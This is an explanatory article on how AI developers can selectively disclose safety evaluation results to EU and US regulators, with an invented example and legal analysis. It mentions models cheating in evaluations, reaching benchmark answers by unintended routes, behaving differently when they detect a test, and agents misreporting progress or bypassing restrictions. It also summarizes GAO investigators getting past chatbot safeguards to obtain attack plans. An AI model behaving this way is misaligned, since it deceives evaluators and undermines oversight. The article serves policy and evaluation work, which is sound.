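# Selective disclosure of model outputs in safety evaluations submitted to regulators

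## Safety submissions and the model outputs shown in them

Before an AI company releases a powerful model, it usually tests whether the model will help people do harm, or do harm on its own, and writes up the results. Some of these reports reach a regulator because the company submits them or because a law requires the company to publish them. A submission, which consists of the report and any supporting material, may draw on thousands of tests but include fewer than ten of the model's responses. Selective disclosure means showing some true results and leaving out others, so that the reader gets a different picture of the risk than the full results support. It can happen unintentionally.

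### How a safety evaluation works

A safety evaluation consists of inputs for a model and a rule for judging each response. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes it from a capability test because it measures how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. The input may be openly harmful, such as a request for self-harm instructions, or innocent but risky, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic also acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that the new model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

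Submissions usually also report capability tests, since a model's willingness to help with an attack matters more if it can help effectively. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the main methods. Automated tests give the model large sets of questions or tasks. Agent tests give it software tools and a multi-step task. In red teaming, experts probe the model's abilities and try to get past its safeguards. In human uplift studies, testers compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests can be run in bulk. Red teaming is slow, and the institute's experts usually try each scenario only once, so it produces informative examples but not a reliable estimate of how often a behaviour occurs.

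The outputs shown in a safety submission depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes how little of this work outsiders can see and suggests that companies' models are substantially more capable than reported.

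Each test leaves a transcript, the full record from the input through any tool use to the final output. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers also uses the word "trajectory". A single-turn transcript contains one message from the tester and one answer from the model, while a multi-turn transcript contains a longer conversation in which later messages build on earlier ones. An agent's transcript typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned, according to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. When the institute ran agents based on nine models through 71 hacking challenges, it collected 6,390 transcripts, an average of ten for each pairing of model and challenge, and many were as long as a novel.

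Evaluators then have the model's outputs scored by a human expert, a program that compares each output with a known answer, or another language model that applies a rubric written by experts. They average the scores, and in a safety test the usual summary is the failure rate, the share of transcripts in which the model did what the testers were looking for, such as giving harmful help.

A pass rate alone doesn't distinguish attempts where an agent lacked the skill from attempts where it refused the task or was flagged for a policy violation. In the hacking exercise, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. The AI Security Institute therefore reads transcripts as well as scoring them, partly to learn whether a model misreports its progress or omits important information.

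### System cards, Model Reports and confidential filings

Developers put these results into several kinds of document, which differ partly in who can read them. System cards are public, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's capabilities, safeguards, effect on users' wellbeing, honesty, safety as an agent and alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer intends). According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the cards for GPT-6.2 include tests of whether agents bypass explicit restrictions, hide obstacles from users or take destructive actions.

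A card may also state whether the model has crossed one of the developer's own risk thresholds, and it can be hard to see how that verdict follows from the numbers. In the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi, who has worked through many of these cards, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 stayed below the company's second biological threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to an extended argument. It makes numbered claims, for instance that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and includes a passage on the scope of its redactions.

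A Model Report is the safety report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give the European AI Office for each of their most capable models. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls Model Reports "basically system cards". That undersells them somewhat. Under the Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a Model Report contains:

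- a description of the model and of how its developer intends it to behave;
- the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would fail;
- evaluation results, with an account of how the testers ran, scored and elicited them, and samples of inputs and outputs;
- the safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

A safety document can be selective in its public version but complete in the confidential version that a regulator receives. The EU's AI Office, for example, receives a Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while the public may get only a summary. Similarly, outside the EU, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a version with five passages that the public version lacks.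 A reviewer therefore has to know which version they are reading.

### An invented evaluation

In this invented example, a developer tests whether its model gives harmful help and collects 2,000 transcripts.

| Transcripts | Number | With harmful help | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Multi-turn | 500 | 34 | 6.8% |
| All | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

In its submission, the developer reports that the model gave harmful help in 0.4% of single-turn tests and mentions that its own limit is 1%. It includes eight transcripts in which the model refuses, but leaves out the multi-turn tests.

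Each statement in the submission is accurate. The published failure rate, 6 out of 1,500, is 0.4%, which is below the 1% limit, and the model did produce all eight refusals. But a reader would conclude that the model fails less than half as often as its developer allows, when over all the transcripts it fails twice as often as allowed. The multi-turn tests, which the published figure leaves out, contain 34 of the 40 failures and have a failure rate of 6.8%, seventeen times the published one. The 0.4% is a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it omits, and the eight refusals make the false impression more vivid.

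The 2% depends partly on the mix of tests. The developer ran three single-turn tests for every multi-turn one; equal numbers would have given 3.6%, and the mix in real use may be different again. This doesn't help the developer much, because at these failure rates the combined figure exceeds 1% whenever multi-turn conversations make up more than about 9.4% of the total.

One would also expect problems in multi-turn conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how a model can respond properly at first but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth.

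In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, such as refusals and account suspensions. The investigators then got around the safeguards with common techniques, and each platform gave them usable information in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer responses, and that GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could serve an attack. These statements can both be true, so a safety submission could show only authentic refusals and leave readers unaware of the attack plans.

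Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends nearly the same questions for safety evaluations. Both worry that a test may be too narrow to support the claim based on it. In the invented case, the test was broad enough to reveal the problem, but the developer reported it more narrowly.

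### Fabrication, error and models that detect a test

The developer would be fabricating evidence if it knowingly reported a false failure rate, such as 0.4% of all 2,000 transcripts, or printed a refusal that the model never gave. A reviewer can catch fabrication by comparing the submission with the genuine records, which contradict it. The same comparison doesn't reveal selective disclosure, because every printed line agrees with the records, so the reviewer has to look for what the submission leaves out.

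The same false line would be an honest error if it were written by mistake, and real system cards contain such errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Anthropic later disclosed in a changelog that it had trained on a reshuffled mix that included the public test set, and added that the reported scores came from a different, semi-private set. It also lowered one of Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better check flagged three more solutions that the model had reached by unintended routes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found models cheating in its own evaluations, which can also leave an honest evaluator with a wrong score. A developer that discovers an error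 like these can correct the number, but the invented case has no number to correct.

When a model behaves differently because it detects a test, the transcripts are a poor guide to how it acts in ordinary use, and printing all 2,000 of them wouldn't fix that. OpenAI warns that such behavior can make an estimate too high or too low. In one of its studies, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to measure) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would guess.

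Models' ability to recognise tests can also create a disclosure problem. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge with access to readings of the model's internal states concluded that, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) finds the wording around the 43% confusing and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. If that's right, readers can't tell how much less they should trust the audit.

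### Good reasons for choosing examples

Choosing examples is not suspicious in itself. A transcript shows readers what a refusal looks like, which a percentage can't do, and a single transcript of harmful help proves that the model can give it. GAO, for example, ran four tests, one per platform. It agreed with Anthropic that so few trials could not give statistical significance or support comparisons among platforms, but the tests still established that harmful help can occur.

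Some transcripts are too dangerous to print. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO kept its prompts and the "recipes" for the attacks out of its report for safety reasons, and a developer whose model has written working bomb instructions has the same reason to withhold them. Trade secrets are also a fair reason, since prompts and tools can reveal methods that a company paid to develop, and the EU's Code lets developers remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary of a Model Report. Trade secrets are a much weaker reason to withhold outputs from the regulator, which must keep what it receives confidential. Length is another reason to leave transcripts out, because nobody will read 6,390 of them if each is as long as a novel.

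But these are all reasons to withhold transcripts, not the 6.8% figure, which gives an attacker no instructions, reveals no method and takes up one line. The developer in the invented case could have printed the same eight refusals next to the full table, so that readers could judge how typical they were.

A reviewer of a safety submission first establishes what the developer had to disclose, then traces how the developer selected its results and checks the report against reporting standards. Next, the reviewer weighs the examples the developer chose and draws a separate sample of transcripts. Finally, the reviewer checks whether the records are complete and decides whether any omission was material, meaning that a reasonable decision-maker would have seen the total evidence differently had the omitted information been included.

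## What developers must disclose to regulators

Leaving a result out of a safety submission is more serious if the developer had a duty to include it, so a reviewer first checks what the rules require. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice must give the AI Office all their relevant test results, along with some randomly chosen outputs. California, New York and Illinois require only summaries of the results, and a developer can comply without showing any outputs. All three states ban misleading statements, though, so a true but incomplete summary could still break the law if it counts as misleading.

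### What goes into an EU Model Report

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models will cross the threshold within a few years.

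Measure 7.3 of the chapter lists the evidence a signatory puts in its Model Report. The central item is "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" from the model. The signatory also explains how scores compare across model versions, across evaluation settings and, where applicable, with human scores. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have fully elicited the model's abilities.

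The same measure contains three rules about outputs. A signatory provides:

- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any particular transcripts that "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk";
- a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples from an evaluation, if the AI Office asks for them.

The random samples show the AI Office what the model typically does, because the developer doesn't choose them. But five samples will usually miss a rare failure, however serious. So it's important that the developer must also submit the transcripts that are most informative about the risk.

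The developer still controls much of what regulators see. It draws the random samples itself, and the Code doesn't specify how. It also first decides which transcripts are material and which evaluations are relevant. For instance, a developer could call a test with bad results a flawed pilot and leave it out as irrelevant. That would be hard to defend, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A high failure rate is relevant to that purpose unless the test was worthless, and a developer that believes it was worthless can report the result and explain why.

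Chinese rules give developers less discretion because the technical document TC260-003 and its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, set sample sizes and pass rates for the outputs of generative AI services.

The Code covers systemic risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Results about ordinary product quality fall outside the Code, so a developer could fairly leave a test of the model's politeness out of its Model Report.

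### When the AI Office gets the report, and what the public sees

Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Only national security law can justify redactions in that copy, so a developer can't redact a failure rate or a transcript as a trade secret.

A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report immediately. The interim report must contain the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable and any information about how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to contain the test results or the samples. A model can therefore be on the market for about three weeks while the AI Office has the developer's argument that it's safe but none of the evidence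 from Measure 7.3.

A signatory must also update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for going ahead no longer holds. The Code's examples include serious incidents, new tools for the model and developments suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A developer that left out a bad result by mistake therefore can't wait for the next model to correct the report if the result undermines its argument. For its most capable models, a signatory generally provides an updated report at least every six months, with a changelog explaining what changed and why. It must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

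Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but it doesn't have to include sample outputs. A developer doesn't have to publish a summary if its model qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

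Signatories also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model's release, and they keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. They provide both to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore ask, long after a release, why a developer didn't report a test it ran.

### Requests for information, access to models and fines

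The Code is voluntary, so a developer that hasn't signed it doesn't have to give the AI Office five random samples. But the AI Act binds developers of these models whether or not they sign, and it gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, ways to get evidence beyond what a developer volunteers.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act requires a developer to draw up, plus any additional information needed to assess whether the developer is complying. This seems broad enough to cover a full set of transcripts. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company may answer through its lawyers, but it remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission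 to make a request when the panel needs the information for its own work.

The Commission can also request access to the model under Article 92 and evaluate it directly. This is the stronger power against selective disclosure, because the Commission can rerun a type of test the developer left out without needing the developer's records.

Fines fall under Article 101. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 101* shows, the ceiling is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies when a developer:

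- breaks the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignores a request for documents or information, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information";
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk;
- refuses the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for a misleading answer, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's other rules on its models. Some commentary gives a ceiling of 1% of turnover for misleading information, but that figure is wrong for developers of these models.

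"Incomplete" is the most useful word here for a reviewer because it covers an answer in which every statement is true. Article 101 applies to negligent as well as intentional conduct, so a developer that carelessly left out its worst test results could be fined even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone.

It's less clear whether this fine applies to a Model Report that a developer hands over without a formal request. Read alone, the phrase about supplying misleading information could cover any information a developer gives the Commission. But the same clause covers failing to answer an Article 91 request, and Article 91 requires such requests to warn of this fine, which suggests that the drafters had answers to requests in mind. The Commission could avoid the question by formally requesting the missing results. If the reply leaves them out again, the case for a fine is much simpler.

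Breaking the Code isn't itself a ground for a fine. A signatory that provides no random samples has broken a commitment, but the Commission would still have to show that the company broke the Act. When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it has to take into account the company's commitments under the Code, as well as the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Before deciding, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

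The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office and a developer discuss the developer's practices, as the first tool of choice. The Commission reserves its formal powers, which go as far as asking a company to withdraw or recall a model, for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

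Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, and called this its first regulatory move under the AI Act. The requests cover the companies' safety and security measures and how they train their models. They followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If these are formal Article 91 requests, a company that submits only its most flattering results risks a fine.

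A right to demand thousands of transcripts is of little use if the AI Office can't analyse them. When the Code came out, its chairs recommended expanding the Office's safety unit to 100 people and changing the Commission's hiring rules so that it could attract technical experts.

### The invented submission under the EU rules

Suppose the developer has signed the Code and the harmful help in the invented evaluation concerns biological weapons, so the Code clearly applies. The developer reported a failure rate of 0.4% in its single-turn tests and printed eight refusals, but left out the multi-turn tests, where the model failed 6.8% of the time.

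This submission breaks Measure 7.3 in several ways. The multi-turn results are relevant to the risk, so they belong in the report. The developer also had to compare scores across settings, which would have put the 6.8% next to the 0.4%. It picked the eight refusals by hand, so they aren't random samples. And it provided none of the 40 transcripts in which the model gave harmful help, although at least some must be material to understanding whether the model helps people build biological weapons.

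The developer could dispute how many random samples it had to provide, because the Code doesn't define where one evaluation ends and another begins. If the single-turn and multi-turn tests are separate evaluations, it had to provide at least ten samples, five of them multi-turn. If they're one evaluation, it had to provide five, which could all happen to be single-turn. In either case the random transcripts would probably all be harmless, so the AI Office would learn more from the developer's report, which must include all relevant results, than from the samples.

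If the AI Office suspected something was missing, it could ask the developer for the results of every multi-turn test and for a larger random sample of the transcripts. It could also test the model. If it ran 50 multi-turn conversations of the same kind and the failure rate was the same 6.8%, it would have about a 97% chance of seeing the model give harmful help at least once.

### California's summaries

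California's SB 53 covers fewer models than the EU's rules. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and only "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, must report test results. The law's text, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), requires these companies to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They may include the report in a system card.

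The report has to contain summaries of:

- the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps that the company took to follow its own safety framework.

Each company writes its own framework, which includes a description of the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, usually every three months.

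The law doesn't require developers to show any model outputs, so they decide which ones to include, if any. It sets no minimum sample, doesn't make developers include the worst transcripts, and has no counterpart to the Commission's powers to demand more information or test the model. It encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures but doesn't require them to.

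The main limit on that freedom is a ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a model or about how the company manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. But the law excuses a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the situation. A developer that honestly but unreasonably believed its summary was fair isn't protected.

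SB 53 allows a developer to redact a document it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These rules don't cover the most obvious form of selective disclosure, which is leaving a result out of a summary. A developer that blacks out the 6.8% figure has to tell readers that something is missing and give a reason. If it instead writes a summary that omits the figure, it has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission or keep a fuller version. A company that wants to hide a number therefore has a reason to prefer a short summary to a full report with redactions.

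In the invented case, the developer would say that SB 53 required a summary and that its own was accurate. The state's attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, would reply that a summary has to reflect the results, and that quoting 0.4% next to a limit of 1% implies that the model is within the limit. The failure rate over all 2,000 transcripts is 2%. The attorney general seems to have the better argument, but it depends on what the statement implies, whereas the EU's AI Office could point to a missing result that the Code required.

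The good-faith exception would depend on why the developer left out the multi-turn tests. The omission might be reasonable if its staff had found a serious flaw in the tests before they knew the scores. If they knew the tests were sound and dropped them after seeing the failures, the exception seems very unlikely to apply.

If the 1% limit comes from the developer's published framework and applies to all the tests, then the model exceeded it, and any claim to have stayed within the framework is false. Failing to comply with its own framework is also a violation, even if the developer says nothing misleading about it.

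However it chose its results, the developer could argue that they fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes human control. Information available elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count, so the developer could argue that its model's answers only repeated what anyone can find in a library. If the harmful help in the tests had been advice on self-harm, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would probably not apply.

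SB 53 fines large developers up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company that only just qualifies as large, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it's trivial. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on misleading statements, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for them.

The law's protections for employees may matter more than its fines, because the employees it protects are likely to know which tests the company ran. A developer can't use a contract to stop staff who assess the risk of serious incidents from reporting a violation of the law to the attorney general, and it can't retaliate if they do.

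### New York's lost word

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally went further than California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) forbids large developers to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents they produce under the act's transparency section. It also requires them to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

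Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to change the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives 19 March as the date the original version took effect, so that version may have applied for about a week. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

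The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with rules very close to California's. It drops the word "omissions" and the duty to keep replicable test records. Illinois has since adopted the same wording on misleading statements.

| Law | What it forbids | When a developer is not liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements | The statement was in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
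| New York, as first signed | False or materially misleading statements or omissions | The developer didn't act knowingly | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York, from 2027 | Materially false or misleading statements | The statement was in good faith and reasonable | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Materially false or misleading statements | The statement was in good faith and reasonable | $1 million, then $3 million |

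Where the table gives two amounts, the second is for later violations. New York's statute caps the new fine for a first violation at $1 million, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" that amount.

The change only partly favours developers. Under the first version, the attorney general had to show that a developer acted knowingly, so a company with badly organised records could have said that nobody noticed the missing tests. The new version drops that requirement and protects a careless statement only if it was also reasonable.

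But removing the word "omissions" matters for the invented case. Under the first version, the attorney general could have pointed to the missing multi-turn results and asked whether the developer knew about them. From 2027, the attorney general will have to identify a statement and show that it misleads. The 0.4% next to the 1% limit is probably such a statement. If the developer had instead written only that it "tested the model for harmful help and refined its safeguards", the omission would be just as large, but the attorney general would have much less to object to. The developer would then have to defend the report as a compliant summary of its results, and that sentence hardly qualifies as one.

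New York's amendment lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, and specifically lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could in principle require random samples like those in the EU. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53 doesn't give California's agency a similarly broad power.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is closely modelled on the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As in those states, developers must summarize their risk assessments and results, and the redaction rules are the same as California's. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly also requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate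 verification of model claims". That will make it easier to compare figures across reports, but it won't reveal figures left out of them.

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's transparency section. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. A developer that doesn't get an audit faces the same penalties as one that makes a misleading statement.

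The auditor checks compliance with a section that includes the ban on misleading statements. In the invented case, an auditor could ask for the results behind the 0.4%, find the 500 multi-turn transcripts and report that the published figure is misleading. The auditor would first have to decide that those results are reasonably necessary to its work, and the developer would have to agree. An auditor that saw its job as checking that a summary exists and that the right people signed it might never open the test data. The law requires the audit report to describe the methodology and the information the auditor reviewed, so a reader should be able to tell which kind of audit it was.

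Regulators may see less than the auditor does. A developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbid it to copy or remove material. The copy of the audit report sent to the state can have the same kinds of redactions as a public document. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must also publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, addresses omissions directly. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly would make it a violation "to omit a material fact" from a certification that developers submit, a phrase that does not appear in SB 315.

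### The federal bill

Congress may replace or add to these state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in early September, so it creates no duties for now.

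Representative Scott Peters, who supports the FRONTIER Act, praises its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" as an alternative to separate rules in fifty states (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The Trump administration also wants fewer state rules and has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. A reviewer therefore needs to check which rules were in force when the submission was made.

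## How results are selected between the test and the report

Before it has any results, a developer decides which tests and prompts to use, which version of the model to test, whether to leave the safeguards on, how much effort to put into elicitation and how many attempts to allow. Once the results are in, it decides how to score them, which runs to exclude, which transcripts to print and how to word the summary. Any of these choices can change how risky the model looks, even if the developer has honest reasons for making it.

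The scores can't have influenced a scoring rule that the developer fixed before anyone saw them. If the developer changed the rule afterwards, it may have had a good reason, but a reviewer should ask what the results would have been under the old rule.

### Tests and prompts

No developer can test everything. Developers often choose a test for the innocent reason that they also ran it on earlier models, which makes the scores comparable. But familiar tests may be easy to pass and so understate the risk, as the single-turn tests did in the invented evaluation.

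A test may also be a poor measure of the ability it targets. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticizes WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, because many of the questions resemble a quiz more than real tasks. Models have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A developer whose model does very well on such a test can fairly argue that a high score doesn't show the model could help anyone in a laboratory. But if no score would have worried the developer, a low score isn't evidence of safety either.

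The clearest sign of this kind of selection is a change from the developer's previous report. If the developer reported a multi-turn test for its last model but not for this one, a reviewer should ask what happened to that test. Reviewers can also compare the number of prompts reported from a public question set with the set's known size to see whether any are missing, but they can't do this for private prompts.

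### The model version

Training may continue during testing, so the testers may have worked with an earlier version of the model than the one customers get. Their results may understate the risk if that version was less capable, or overstate it if it had less safety training.

Readers can look for an exact version identifier and a test date in the report. A product name isn't enough because, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, the same name can refer to changing weights, system prompts, filters and tools.

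A model's name can mislead readers about which version was tested, as with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In spring 2025 Meta entered a version of it on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The entry's name ended in "Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator, LMArena (now Arena), wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this model to appeal to human voters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview, also quoted by Willison, that the released version had no such tuning, "so it's further down". The high score was genuine, but Meta hadn't released the version that earned it. A safety test would have the same problem if it used a version with extra refusal training that the released model lacked.

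### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testing with safeguards on shows how the product behaves, and testing with them off shows what an attacker could get by bypassing them or stealing the model. Because both are reasonable to measure, a developer can give an innocent reason for reporting only one. Reporting only the results with safeguards can hide a dangerous ability, while reporting only those without them can hide how readily the product complies with dangerous requests.

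*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) compared what companies had reported. OpenAI gave results both with and without safeguards for its o1 model. Anthropic gave results only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, and mentioned that refusals had become more frequent without giving a refusal rate.

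The researchers, who work at FAR.AI, then tested four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which the models almost never refused. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone developing a chemical weapon might make, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied with them.

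| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A regulator who saw only the knowledge scores would think o1 and GPT-4o were equally dangerous. The compliance rates alone would instead lead the regulator to group o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did much worse on chemistry.

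These numbers are rough. With 39 requests, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 50% is about 16 percentage points. That's small enough to distinguish it from the other three models, but differences among those three mean little. Epoch AI's doubts about WMDP also apply to the knowledge scores. The conclusion also depends on the limits chosen. The researchers illustrated their argument with limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which Bowen and colleagues call arbitrary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). If 80% accuracy were acceptable, none of the four models would count as dangerously knowledgeable.

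One objection to their proposal is that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety. If a model can't help build a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still show whether the safeguards would work on a later, more capable model. But for a regulator judging the current release, the objection seems fairly strong, provided the testers elicited the model's abilities well. It's much weaker when the developer's argument is a high refusal rate. The model's underlying abilities still matter then, because people get around safeguards, as GAO's investigators did on four platforms.

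A developer may also avoid making a version without safeguards because someone could steal it. That's a legitimate worry, but Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can address it. Practice has changed since their survey. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one for tests in June 2026.

Reports may describe a tested model as "helpful-only", "low-refusal" or "without guardrails", but none of these phrases guarantees that the model never refused. For instance, when Meta tested Llama 3.1's hacking abilities "without guardrails", the model still refused some requests, so its score may have understated what it could do.

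### Elicitation and the number of attempts

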